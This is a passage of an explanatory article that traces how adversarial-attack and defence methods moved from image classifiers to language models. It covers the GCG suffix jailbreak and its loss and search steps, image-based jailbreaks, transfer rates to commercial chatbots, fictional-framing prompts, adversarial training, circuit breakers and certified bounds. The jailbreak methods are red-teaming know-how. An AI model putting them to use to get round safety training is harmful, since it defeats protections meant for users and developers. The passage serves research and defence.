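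Either Vicuna's training had made it robust or the attacks were too weak to show whether it was. To find out, Carlini and colleagues tested the attacks on problems that they knew had solutions. They put huge numbers of short strings in front of opening passages from Wikipedia, ran GPT-2 on the results, and picked out next words that it produced only about once in a million tries. The attack had to find any string that led to the same rare word, and brute force had already shown that at least one existed.

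ARCA solved 11% of these problems and GBDA 3%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved 31% and 10%. The target words were harmless, and the researchers used GPT-2 because brute force on a larger model would have taken too much computation, so the result doesn't prove that Vicuna had successful inputs of the same kind. It does show that the searches were weak. If a search misses most of the known solutions on an easy model, we learn very little from its failure on a harder one.

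Attacks through images were more conclusive. Models that read both text and images convert an image into embeddings and feed these to the language model along with the words. Changing the pixels therefore lets an attacker adjust the embeddings smoothly, which typed text doesn't allow. Carlini and colleagues started from random noise and ran PGD for at most 500 steps, with no real limit on how much the image could change. They got toxic output every time on all four open models they tested. The models differed in how much the image had to change, and the most vulnerable needed only about a third as much change as the next.

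They concluded that the language model inside was easy to break and that text attacks were failing only because the search was too weak. They conjectured that a better search would succeed with text alone, and one did within weeks.

### The suffix attack of July 2023

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) algorithm. Carlini and Milad Nasr, who had worked on the June test, were co-authors. The team had found that attacking the embeddings directly was easy, but the resulting embeddings typically matched no real tokens, and public chat services accept only text.

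GCG adds a suffix of 20 tokens to a request and adjusts only the suffix. The search aims for an opening in which the model agrees and restates the request. For a request to write a poem about tea, the target might be "Sure, here is a poem about tea". The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model begins with exactly those words:

L = −log p(target opening | request + suffix)

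People who wrote jailbreaks by hand had already noticed that a model that starts by agreeing tends to keep complying, and Zou and colleagues took the idea from them. The model's opening needs to restate the request because a suffix that amounted to "never mind, tell me a joke" would also get the model to say "Sure" and then answer a different question.

GCG's search is close to AutoPrompt's. At each step, it uses the gradient to shortlist 256 replacement tokens for each position in the suffix. It then draws 512 single-token swaps at random from these shortlists, runs the model on each, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. AutoPrompt picks one position first and tests only swaps there, while GCG tests swaps across all positions. The researchers called this change seemingly minor, but with the same amount of computation it made a large difference.

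One step of the attack, with invented numbers, shows why the checking matters. Suppose the request is "Write a note about tea", the suffix is the word "please", and the attacker wants the reply to begin with "Ahoy". The model gives "Ahoy" a probability of 1%, so the loss is 4.61. There are five candidates to replace "please", but the attacker can run the model on only three of them.

| Candidate | Change in loss predicted by the gradient | Probability of "Ahoy" after the swap | Loss after the swap |
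|---|---|---|---|
| harbour | −1.9 | 0.8% | 4.83 |
| pirate | −1.4 | 12% | 2.12 |
| sailor | −0.9 | 5% | 3.00 |
| quickly | −0.1 | not run | not run |
| table | +0.3 | not run | not run |

The gradient ranks "harbour" first, but that swap makes the loss slightly worse than with "please". An attacker who followed the gradient alone, as the simplest version of HotFlip does, would choose "harbour". GCG runs the model on the three shortlisted words and picks "pirate". The gradient still saved the attacker from trying "quickly" and "table". GCG then computes a new gradient, because the swap may have changed every slope.

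To make one suffix work for many requests, Zou and colleagues summed the gradients and losses over 25 requests, adding each new request only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. To make it work on many models, they also summed the losses over two sizes of the open chat model Vicuna and, in one run, two sizes of another open chat model, Guanaco.

### What the 2023 numbers show

Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt, GBDA and PEZ, a method that adjusts embeddings by gradient and repeatedly maps them to real tokens. One task required the model to produce an exact harmful string, and the other required only a reasonable attempt at carrying out a harmful request. The table gives each method's attack success rates when working on one string or request at a time.

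| Method | Exact string, Vicuna | Exact string, Llama 2 | Harmful request, Vicuna | Harmful request, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88% | 57% | 99% | 56% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 95% | 45% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

GBDA and PEZ, the methods closest to the image attacks, did worst. Both search for a solution in small, continuous steps but must end with real tokens. The two methods that did well use the gradient only to choose which candidates to test. The gradient was a useful contribution from image research, but copying that field's main method directly failed.

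On harmful requests to Vicuna, AutoPrompt, a 2020 tool built to study what models know, succeeded 95% of the time, against 99% for GCG. In June, a month before those July results, Carlini and colleagues had got no more than 8% on Vicuna with ARCA, although ARCA had outperformed AutoPrompt in Jones and colleagues' own tests. The two experiments differed in several ways, so the comparison is rough. One big difference was that the June search had to force a particular toxic phrase, while the July search only had to make the model start by agreeing. If that explains much of the gap, the key change came from people who wrote jailbreaks by hand. GCG's better search did matter on Llama 2, Meta's more carefully trained chat model, where a single GCG suffix worked on 84% of requests it had not been built on, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt's.

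The transfer of attacks between models drew the most attention. Suffixes built on Vicuna and Guanaco also worked on commercial models whose weights the researchers had never seen. The paper's introduction gives success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM 2, and 2.1% on Claude. The detailed results are less even, with rates of 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 47.9% on an older Claude model. The 2.1% figure is for Claude 2.

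These rates also count an attack as successful if any one of several suffixes worked. The single suffix built on both Vicuna and Guanaco succeeded 47.4% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 29.1% on GPT-4. Without any attack, GPT-4 complied with 8% of the requests.

Zou and colleagues suggested that GPT-3.5 did so badly because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which makes it something like a copy. Image researchers had long known that attacks transfer more easily between a model and its copy than between unrelated models. The chat interface for Claude 2 also seemed to screen incoming text before it reached the model, which may have lowered the attacks' success rate against Claude 2.

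In a smaller experiment in the same paper, one of the researchers took the requests that still failed on GPT-3.5 after the search and spent up to 30 seconds rewording each by hand. Nearly all of them then succeeded.

### Why the attack came when it did

Almost every part of GCG had been available since 2020, and Zou and colleagues asked why nobody had built it sooner. They guessed that it was because earlier attacks on text had targeted classifiers. An attack on a classifier had to preserve the text's meaning, so fooling one with a string of junk proved nothing. They thought the view that attacks must preserve meaning might still have dominated when people began attacking chat models.

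If so, the rule about small changes that the text researchers took from images slowed them down.

The rule probably did little harm. Wallace and colleagues had already dropped it in 2019, and the general public had no chat model with refusal training to attack until ChatGPT came out, eight months before GCG.

Zou and colleagues also suspected that automated attacks, being faster and more effective than manual ones, might make many existing safety methods inadequate. This was reasonable to expect from image research, where simple programs easily beat people.

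### The record since 2023

These success rates are all for models from 2023. The researchers told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the attack before publishing, and expected the examples in their paper to stop working. Others soon proposed filters to detect text as unnatural as a GCG suffix.

Attacks transferred much less reliably than the first results suggested. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, built suffixes with the same method and tried them on 13 open models. They reproduced the result on GPT-3.5 but saw little effect on GPT-4. The suffixes did particularly badly on the chat versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling, which had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback or a related method. On one model from each of these three families, the suffixes did not raise the success rate on average. Suffixes built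 on the smaller Llama 2 model didn't even work on the larger one.

Meade and colleagues also ran the search directly on the trained models, and it often failed there too. On the larger Llama 2 model, the suffixes raised the success rate by an average of only four percentage points. Models trained only to imitate good answers looked safe when asked plainly but were easy to break. Meade and colleagues conclude that GCG doesn't reliably find suffixes that transfer to the better-trained models, but they don't rule out that such suffixes exist.

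Part of the difference from 2023 comes from the scoring. Meade and colleagues used a classifier to decide whether an answer was harmful, and criticised the older practice of looking for particular phrases. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), GCG succeeded on one very small model 93.3% of the time when the researchers checked how the answer began, but 62.6% when GPT-4o judged the whole answer. GCG was also less effective on larger models.

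Suffixes still sometimes transfer between models. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that success depended on the model, the request and the particular suffix. Suffixes built on a Llama model with stronger safety training also worked better on a Qwen model than suffixes built on the Qwen model worked on the Llama model.

The most recent test of this kind, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), concerns prompt injection against AI agents. Researchers built GCG suffixes on a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and tried them on seven others. The suffixes worked about 25% to 36% of the time on other Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, so these rates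 don't measure how well the same suffixes would get around refusals. But they are consistent with Meade and colleagues' finding that attack transfer is unreliable, although here the suffixes kept some of their effect within one model family.

GCG needs a model's weights, which the leading commercial developers don't publish, and a suffix built on an open model probably won't work on a closed one. This severely limits the attack for anyone outside those companies. For researchers who have the weights, it remains a convenient way to test a model, provided they don't treat a failed attack as proof of safety.

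### Plain language wins

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) judged gradient attacks on text "still unreliable" and recommended methods that work on the text directly. Several of them had also worked on GCG or on the June 2023 test, so they had no obvious reason to understate how well these attacks work. They describe the existing automated attacks as slow, compute-heavy and hard to tune. Finding a single 20-token GCG suffix takes 500 steps of 512 model runs each, or 256,000 runs in total. Experts who write prompts by trial and error routinely do better.

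Nasr and colleagues trace this to the image work. In most of computer security, the best attacks come from people using software tools. Image classifiers were an exception, because a program such as PGD could break them far better than any person could, with little compute. When researchers turned to language models, they expected the same and put their effort into reproducing the success of gradient-based attacks. On this account, the image work gave them a method but also misled them about how well it would work. Zou and colleagues' prediction that automated attacks would outdo manual ones looks like an example of that expectation.

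Gradient attacks can still work. In the same group's test of 12 defences, one such attack succeeded 96% of the time against a protective prompt that its designers had found with a gradient search. But an attack that needed no gradients from the target model did slightly better, at 98%. It had one language model propose prompts, scored the results, and trained that model to propose better ones. One prompt it found is an ordinary English paragraph that presents the request as research for a spy novel. People had been using fictional framings like this since the first weeks of ChatGPT.

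Plain language may do better because all chat models have learned to follow instructions and play along with a story, while a meaningless suffix depends on one model's particular weights. Plain language also gets past filters that search for gibberish. Like the older attacks, the newer automated ones use a program that proposes an input, measures how close it came, and tries again. But that loop is a general idea, so it's hard to credit image research with it.

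### Pictures as a way in

Pictures offered the best chance of reusing the methods developed against image classifiers. After the 100% success rates of 2023, a natural next step was to use open models to build one picture that would make closed models answer any harmful request. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports a large attempt at this, inspired by GCG's success with text. The researchers tested more than 40 models that read both text and images, and had great difficulty finding pictures that worked broadly across them.

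They found that attacks transferred partially between nearly identical models, such as a model and a copy of it with some additional training. Changing how training connected the image part to the language part was enough to prevent the transfer. One explanation they offer is that an image has so many pixels to adjust that the search can find a solution that works only on the model being attacked. This would mean that the smoothness and size of the image input, which make the attack easy on one model, also make it hard to reuse on another.

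The outcome surprised people who knew the older literature, because attacks had commonly transferred between image classifiers since 2013. It also gave developers of closed models a little more time than the results on open models suggested.

That margin was shrinking by October 2026. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Jailbreak Connectivity* that automated search now finds altered pictures that also work on some closed commercial models.

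## Adversarial training, from image classifiers to language models

Once programs such as PGD could quickly find the worst change to a picture, trainers could use them for adversarial training. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, count adversarial training among "the few reliable methods" of the past decade, when many other defences failed once someone tested them properly. It was the obvious defence to try against jailbreaks, but nobody had a program that found jailbreaks as quickly as PGD finds altered pictures.

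### An attack in every training step

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training pictures small. Mądry and colleagues set a harder goal, which was to keep the average small even after an attacker has altered every picture:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the change to a picture, S is the set of changes the attacker may make (for example, those that keep every pixel value within 8/255 of the original), and E is the average over the training pictures x and their labels y. The inner maximum is an attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered pictures.

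In practice, the software holds the weights fixed and runs PGD on each picture in a batch from a random starting point. It then holds the altered pictures fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them, using the correct labels. This changes the network slightly, so the attack starts from scratch on the next batch.

This shortcut leaves out the fact that the worst change to a picture depends on the weights. To justify it, Mądry and colleagues relied on Danskin's theorem. Under that theorem, if the attack finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth, the gradient at the worst picture is also the right gradient for the whole objective. Neither condition quite holds, since the loss has kinks and PGD only gets close to the maximum, but the loss under attack still fell steadily in their experiments.

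They trained with seven attack steps of 2/255 each. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and the update takes another pair, so each update needs about eight times the normal computation. This rough count would give eleven times for training with a ten-step attack, but *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts it at nine.

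Adversarial training takes less compute with fewer attack steps, but it can then fail suddenly. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in about half of its runs until the researchers added a guard against collapse. With the guard, a small network reached a robust accuracy of 50.45%. The only method that did better in their comparison used several attack steps per update and took several times as much compute.

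### From 44% to 74%, and then a plateau

With ordinary training, Mądry and colleagues' larger network got 95.2% of CIFAR-10 pictures right. With adversarial training, it got 87.3% right without an attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. They called this result significant but "still far from satisfactory", and expected larger networks to improve it. Size mattered a great deal in their experiments, and some very small networks trained against PGD learned nothing and gave every picture the same label.

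RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, has recorded the progress since then. It tests each classifier with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that is stronger than PGD alone. These are some of its entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 as of April 2026.

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
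| Extra unlabelled pictures (2019) | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Larger network and extra pictures (2020) | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 50 million synthetic pictures (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 300 million synthetic pictures (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

More than half of the improvement on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard came in the first two years or so. The best entry dates from 2024, and nothing had beaten it almost two years later. One classifier scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but RobustBench lists it at 73.10% because an attack adapted to its extra component fooled it more often. CIFAR-10 has only ten categories of image, and each image is tiny.

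Bartoldson and colleagues produced the 73.71% entry. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted curves to the results. From these curves, they predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, however much data and computing power anyone uses. They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips. Their best network took a little over 10²¹, about a billionth as many.

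Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated from a small study that people score only about 90% on the attacked pictures, because in roughly one case in ten the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. Some of the best model's shortfall from a perfect score therefore reflects a flaw in the test. But the gap between its 74% and the human 90% is real, and better training recipes have been closing it very slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues found this worrying for larger systems, because a problem that remains unsolved on a toy dataset after so much effort may be impractical to solve for a chat model.

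### The cost on ordinary pictures

Adversarial training also makes classifiers less accurate on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended classifiers with the best ordinary ones. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% accuracy on unaltered pictures, against 99.5% for the best ordinary model, so they make nearly 13 times as many mistakes. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred kinds of picture, the ten most robust models trail the best ordinary model by 21 points.

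Part of this gap exists because the best ordinary models use better architectures. When Bunzel compared each defended CIFAR-10 classifier with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design, the average gap fell from 12 points to about 7.6. The 7.6 figure is approximate because he had to use a similar design for more than half of the classifiers.

A toy example shows one way the loss can happen. Suppose each picture has one bold feature, 0.5 above mid-grey for cats and 0.5 below for dogs, that is right for 90% of pictures. Each picture also has 100 faint values, 0.03 above mid-grey for cats and 0.03 below for dogs, that are always right. Ordinary training can produce a classifier that adds up the faint values and labels every picture correctly. But an attacker who is allowed to change each value by 8/255, about 0.031, can push all the faint values just past mid-grey and make the classifier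 get every picture wrong.

Adversarial training would teach the classifier to use the bold feature instead, because a change of 0.031 can't overturn it. The classifier would then be right 90% of the time, whether or not anyone attacked it. It would lose ten percentage points of accuracy by ignoring information that was true but fragile, much like the brittle patterns that Ilyas and colleagues blamed for adversarial examples.

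The equivalent problem for a chat model is refusing harmless requests. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) point out in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that a model trained only on harmful prompts and refusals soon refuses everything. Any such training therefore has to include plenty of ordinary requests, and trainers also have to get the balance between the two right.

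### Why protection stops at the attacks in training

The min-max objective penalises the network only for errors within the set S. Mądry and colleagues saw the effect of this limit in their digit classifier, which withstood changes as large as those in its training but lost accuracy sharply just beyond them. It also resisted some attacks that measured the size of a change differently. But in Gilmer and colleagues' test, a new background was enough to defeat the best defended digit classifier.

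*Auto-ART* (2026) reports a worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points between different ways of measuring a change, averaged over ten classifiers from the RobustBench list. Jain and colleagues argue more generally that an adaptive attacker will choose a different type of change.

The attack used in training also has to be strong, even within S. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network with the one-step attack at the full bound, it learned to handle one-step attacks but had no resistance to PGD and did badly on ordinary pictures. The one-step attack produces such a limited set of changes that the network can learn to recognise them without becoming robust to others.

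Both limits are worse for jailbreaks. There is no agreed set S, and for most of 2023 no automated attack was both strong and fast. Developers could still train on jailbreaks that people had written, but they had no reason to expect much protection against new ones.

### Redwood's injury classifier

Some AI safety researchers tried adversarial training on text before ChatGPT existed. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tested whether adversarial training could produce a system that almost never fails in a particular way. Their system read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and it failed if the fourth described an injury to a character. One language model wrote candidate sentences, and a second, smaller model screened them.

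They first trained the screening model on about 166,000 labelled story excerpts. Then they attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each:

1. Contractors wrote injurious examples by hand that the classifier scored as safe, which gave 1,492 training excerpts.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased those examples, and the researchers kept the versions that still fooled the classifier, which gave 12,514 more.
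3. Contractors rewrote excerpts with the help of a tool, which gave another 4,904.

The tool used the gradient to find and highlight the words that most affected the classifier's score, and suggested replacements ranked by how much they would lower that score. This amounted to a gradient attack in which a person had to make the final choice, because no program could judge whether the new sentence still described an injury.

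Adversarial training increased the average time contractors needed to find a new failure from 20 to 44 minutes without the tool, and from 13 to 26 minutes with it. This roughly doubled the time an attacker would need, with little loss in story quality, and the remaining failures tended to be less blatant. But contractors kept finding them, and less than an hour per failure isn't much protection against a determined attacker.

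Adversarial training also made no visible difference on ordinary stories. The original and final classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injurious excerpts in the test set. Both were very strict, rejecting about a quarter of harmless excerpts.

Ziegler was more critical in a post a few months later, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. He wrote that the team had fallen well short of its original aim, a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced text describing an injury. But he didn't think the project proved that the approach can't work, because the team might have made poor choices in training.

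As in adversarial training for image classifiers, the attackers targeted the current classifier, which the researchers updated partway through two of the rounds. But the attacks came in a few large batches, not at every training step, and people supplied most of them. Ziegler and colleagues cite the image work, but say their method most resembles an earlier project in which people attacked a filter for offensive speech.

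### The baseline tests of 2023

Within about two months of the GCG suffix attack, Jain and colleagues had tested the standard types of image defence against it. They tried one or two simple examples each of detection, cleaning up the input, and adversarial training.

Their detector measured perplexity, which is how surprising a language model finds a text. For a text of n tokens:

log(perplexity) = −(1/n) × the sum of log p(each token, given the tokens before it)

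Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. GCG suffixes are gibberish, so their perplexity is very high. A filter that rejected any prompt with higher perplexity than the plain harmful requests in the test set caught nearly every suffix attack on five open models. It also rejected about 6% of ordinary instructions, and a stricter version that checked the text in short stretches rejected about 9%. Jain and colleagues thought these rates were too high for a filter working alone.

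Jain and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter and added perplexity to the loss that GCG minimises. GCG could then usually get past the simple filter, but only about 20% of its suffixes passed the stricter one at the highest perplexity weight that left the attack with any effect. Shorter suffixes of ten tokens did somewhat better. Image researchers would expect such a simple defence to fail at once, and Jain and colleagues call the result a "stark departure" from the vision literature.

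Paraphrasing also worked well. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT reword each prompt before the target model saw it, which cut the attack success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same as with no attack. On Guanaco it fell from 96% to 33%, against 31% with no attack. The rewording made the models' answers to ordinary questions worse, by 10 to 15% in one benchmark. An attacker who knows the paraphrasing model can also target it directly. Jain and colleagues found an input that made a small Llama 2 model, when told to paraphrase, repeat a ten-token attack string unchanged.

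Adversarial training did worst of the three. GCG took hours to make one suffix, and Jain and colleagues estimated that such attacks needed 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on images, which made it impractical to run one for every training example. Instead they used harmful prompts that people had written while red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) for Anthropic. They trained a small LLaMA model on ordinary instructions, but one time in five they substituted one of these prompts, with a refusal as the correct answer.

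| Training | Complied with plain harmful requests | Complied when GCG attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions only | 95% | 96% |
| One in five replaced by red-team prompts | 94% | 96% |
| Ordinary training, then further training with red-team prompts | 89% | 95% |

A more aggressive version, which also pushed the model away from the harmful answers, made it repeat the same word over and over, even when harmful prompts made up only 5% of the mixture.

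These numbers are weak evidence about Mądry and colleagues' method, because the model never saw a GCG suffix in training, but they show that a few hundred training steps on human-written attacks gave no protection against a different kind of attack. The model still complied with 89% of plain requests, so the training had barely taught it to refuse.

The perplexity filter and the paraphraser looked more effective than they were because both exploited the weakness of one search algorithm. Jain and colleagues cautioned that text search might improve quickly, though it might not. Attackers didn't need better search, because fluent jailbreaks get past perplexity filters, as Derya and Sunar (2026) note in *Revisiting JBShield*.

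### Attacking with suffixes during training

The next step was to make GCG practical to run during training. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark that compared 18 attack methods on 33 language models, introduced a training method called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, or R2D2. It keeps a pool of suffixes and improves each one with a few GCG steps at a time while the model trains. Reusing the suffixes spreads the computation over many updates, and the attacks keep changing as the model changes. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the aim as developing attacks and defences together.

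This training is much closer to Mądry and colleagues' objective than anything Jain and colleagues had the compute to run. *HarmBench* reported state-of-the-art robustness against GCG, the attack used in training, but the model was much less robust against automated methods that reword the request in ordinary language.

R2D2's robustness did not last long against adaptive attacks. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) reported a 100% attack success rate on the model, as judged by GPT-4. R2D2 was especially vulnerable to prompts that contain examples of a model complying, which look nothing like a GCG suffix. Adversarial training had protected it against one type of attack, as it does for image classifiers.

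### Training on altered embeddings and hidden states

Researchers could also avoid searching through tokens by running PGD on the embeddings. The resulting vectors usually match no real tokens, but that doesn't matter because trainers can feed any vectors directly into the model.

The objective then looks almost the same as the one for images:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, e(x) + δ, refusal) ]

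Here e(x) is the list of embeddings for a harmful request, δ is a small change to them, and the loss is low when the model refuses. A separate term keeps the model useful on ordinary requests. The attack takes a few gradient steps rather than hundreds of thousands of model runs.

According to Jain and colleagues, researchers had by 2019 altered embeddings while training language models, but to improve general performance rather than robustness. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) applied the technique to jailbreaks in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. They trained five small open models this way and reported that all of them became much more resistant to GCG and to two attacks that produce readable text. This was encouraging because the training had not used any of those attacks.

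It's not obvious why training a model to refuse requests with altered embeddings should protect it against jailbreaks. A small region around a request's embeddings may not contain the embeddings of any other real sentence, and a jailbreak can add whole paragraphs. The altered embeddings may make the model behave as if the request were slightly different, so that learning to refuse in all those cases teaches it to rely less on the exact wording. But that is a guess, and nothing in the training objective guarantees it.

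In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) altered a model's hidden states during training instead of its input. In a language model, a hidden state is the list of numbers the model holds for a token after each layer, which the next layer takes as its input. They argued that it may be easier to trigger a bad behaviour by altering hidden states than to find an input that causes it, so developers can train against failures without knowing which inputs cause them. In their tests on image and text models, this usually made the models more resistant to new kinds of attack than altering the input did, and usually reduced accuracy less.

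Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) aimed the method at particular harmful answers. They reported that it made models more resistant to jailbreaks than R2D2 did, with orders of magnitude less computation. Moving away from tokens therefore clearly reduced the computation needed.

Schwinn and Geisler list the embedding method among the few approaches that held up, although Schwinn helped develop it. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested defences against human attackers. Experienced red-teamers held whole conversations with several defended models, including one trained on altered hidden states. They succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences for which automated, single-message attacks had reported success rates in single digits.

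The defended models were still harder to break automatically, so that result doesn't show that the training was useless. But it does suggest that the small changes used in training are quite different from the changes a person makes over a long conversation, just as pixel changes were quite different from a new background.

### Circuit breakers and the re-test

One of the best-known defences of 2024 came from some of the people behind GCG, and it left the attack out of training. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) proposed to change what happens inside the model when it starts to produce harmful content, whatever prompt led to it. The method, Representation Rerouting, uses one collection of harmful examples and another of ordinary ones. For the harmful examples, training lowers this quantity:

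max( 0, cos(h_new, h_old) )

Here h_old is the original model's hidden state, h_new is the hidden state of the model being trained, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Pushing the cosine to zero disrupts the state that would have led to a harmful answer, so the model tends to stop partway or produce nonsense. For the ordinary examples, training keeps the new hidden states close to the old ones.

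The approach was attractive because the trainer no longer needed to guess which attacks would come. The researchers tested two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, against many attacks, including a very strong one that directly changes the input embeddings by any amount. That attack's reported success rate was 15.7% on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama 3.

Schwinn and Geisler found this suspicious, because an attack with no limit on the change should always succeed. They kept the original evaluation code and made three changes:

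- They replaced the original way of taking steps with signed gradient steps, the same kind that PGD takes on pixels.
- They started the search from an ordinary sentence of instructions, where the original attack had started from a row of identical letters.
- They had the model write a full answer after every five steps, 20 answers in all for each request, and counted a success if any of them was harmful.

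The first two changes raised the success rate to 57.2% on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama 3. The third raised both to 100%. The researchers say they did no tuning.

Counting the best of 20 answers gives the judge model 20 chances to raise a false alarm, which could inflate the score. Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 answers that the judge had flagged and found one mistake, on a request where other answers had broken the model anyway. They also found three harmful answers among 20 that the judge had passed as harmless. The 100% figure is therefore probably close to right.

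The same attack also had a 100% success rate on three models without circuit breakers, so its results don't distinguish a good defence from none. Schwinn and Geisler say it is an unrealistically strong test for a model behind a company's chat window, where users can't change the embeddings. It matters most for models whose weights anyone can download. The two also reported early signs that hand-written jailbreaks worked on circuit breakers, and in 2025 Nasr and colleagues broke circuit breakers in their test of 12 defences.

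The re-test is a good example of image research helping directly. Schwinn and Geisler knew which result to distrust because of what had happened with image classifiers, and they took one of the changes that exposed the problem from the standard image attack.

### What developers do when they retrain

Companies that run chat models collect attacks from red-teamers and users, train the next version to resist them, and repeat. In Wei and colleagues' tests, Claude v1.3 looked like an early case, since it refused every role-play attack but other kinds of attack worked on it. People often call this process adversarial training, but whether the term fits depends on where the attacks come from.

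If the developer collects the attacks beforehand, they stay the same while the model changes. The model can lower its loss by learning what those particular attacks have in common, and training never tests whether a slightly different attack would now work. Jain and colleagues ran this experiment on a small scale. But in Mądry and colleagues' objective, the attack starts again after every update, so a change that defeats only earlier attacks doesn't help for long.

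The loops that developers have described lie somewhere between the two. Google DeepMind ran automated attacks against Gemini, trained the model on those attacks, and then attacked the new version (*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, 2025). In a December 2025 post about its Atlas browser, OpenAI described an attacker model that learns by reinforcement learning to hijack the browser's agent. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against the attacks that succeed.

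In both cases, a program searches for attacks on a recent version of the model, as the inner maximum requires. But the search happens in rounds, as it did at Redwood, so the model may go through many updates before the attacks change. The attacker also has to find ordinary text rather than small changes to numbers, so nobody can claim that the search comes close to the true maximum.

Both examples concern prompt injection, where success is easier to score. A program can check whether the agent sent the email or leaked the password. Scoring a jailbreak requires a judge, and an attacker model trained against a poor judge will learn to fool it. This may be one reason the same loop is harder to run for jailbreaks.

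Google still recommends other layers of protection around the model, and OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

### What survived the move

The min-max objective still shapes how researchers think about defending language models. R2D2 and the embedding methods try to apply it directly, and the developers' loops follow it more loosely. But the objective requires a set of allowed attacks, and there isn't a good one for jailbreaks. Researchers can still find the strongest attack among suffixes or small changes to embeddings, and training on it protects the model best against the kinds of attack they included.

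The move into continuous space is the clearest technical idea that language-model research took from work on image classifiers. It let researchers use PGD again in a setting where it works, and it cut the computation enough to make adversarial training practical for language models. It also seems to be the idea that people without a background in image research would have taken longest to find. However, the evidence for it comes mostly from small open models and from the researchers who developed it, and skilled people still got through one of the resulting defences.

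Training on attacks is the most widespread of the three habits and owes the least to image research. The closest precedent for Redwood's work was a project on offensive speech, and any company that sees users break its product will want to train on what they did. Image research could have added a warning that such training achieves little when the attacks come from a fixed set or a weak search. Jain and colleagues knew this well and said openly that they were making do with a substitute.

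Research on image classifiers also gave a fair idea of how much adversarial training could achieve. After years of work on small images, with an attack that was fast, strong and easy to score, the best classifier still failed on about a quarter of them. A developer who took that result seriously would have expected adversarial training to make jailbreaks slower to find, as it did for Redwood's contractors, and would have added other safeguards around the model.

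## Certified defences and what their guarantees cover

When an attack on a defended model fails, a stronger one might still succeed, and adversarial training never removes this doubt. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, complained that researchers had broken many of the defences submitted to a leading conference before the review period ended. They wanted a certified defence, proven to hold against any perturbation within a set bound, even if the attacker knew everything about the classifier.

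### Bounding every possible output

Nobody can certify a classifier by trying every allowed picture. With a bound of 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 values, so the number of combinations has thousands of digits. One alternative, interval bounds, computes the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network could reach, layer by layer.

Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, both equal to 0.5, and an attacker may move each by up to 0.1. The first layer computes u = a + b and v = a, and the network answers "cat" if u − v is above zero. Under attack, u is at least 0.8 and v is at most 0.6, so u − v is at least 0.2. The answer is therefore always "cat", and we know this without running an attack.

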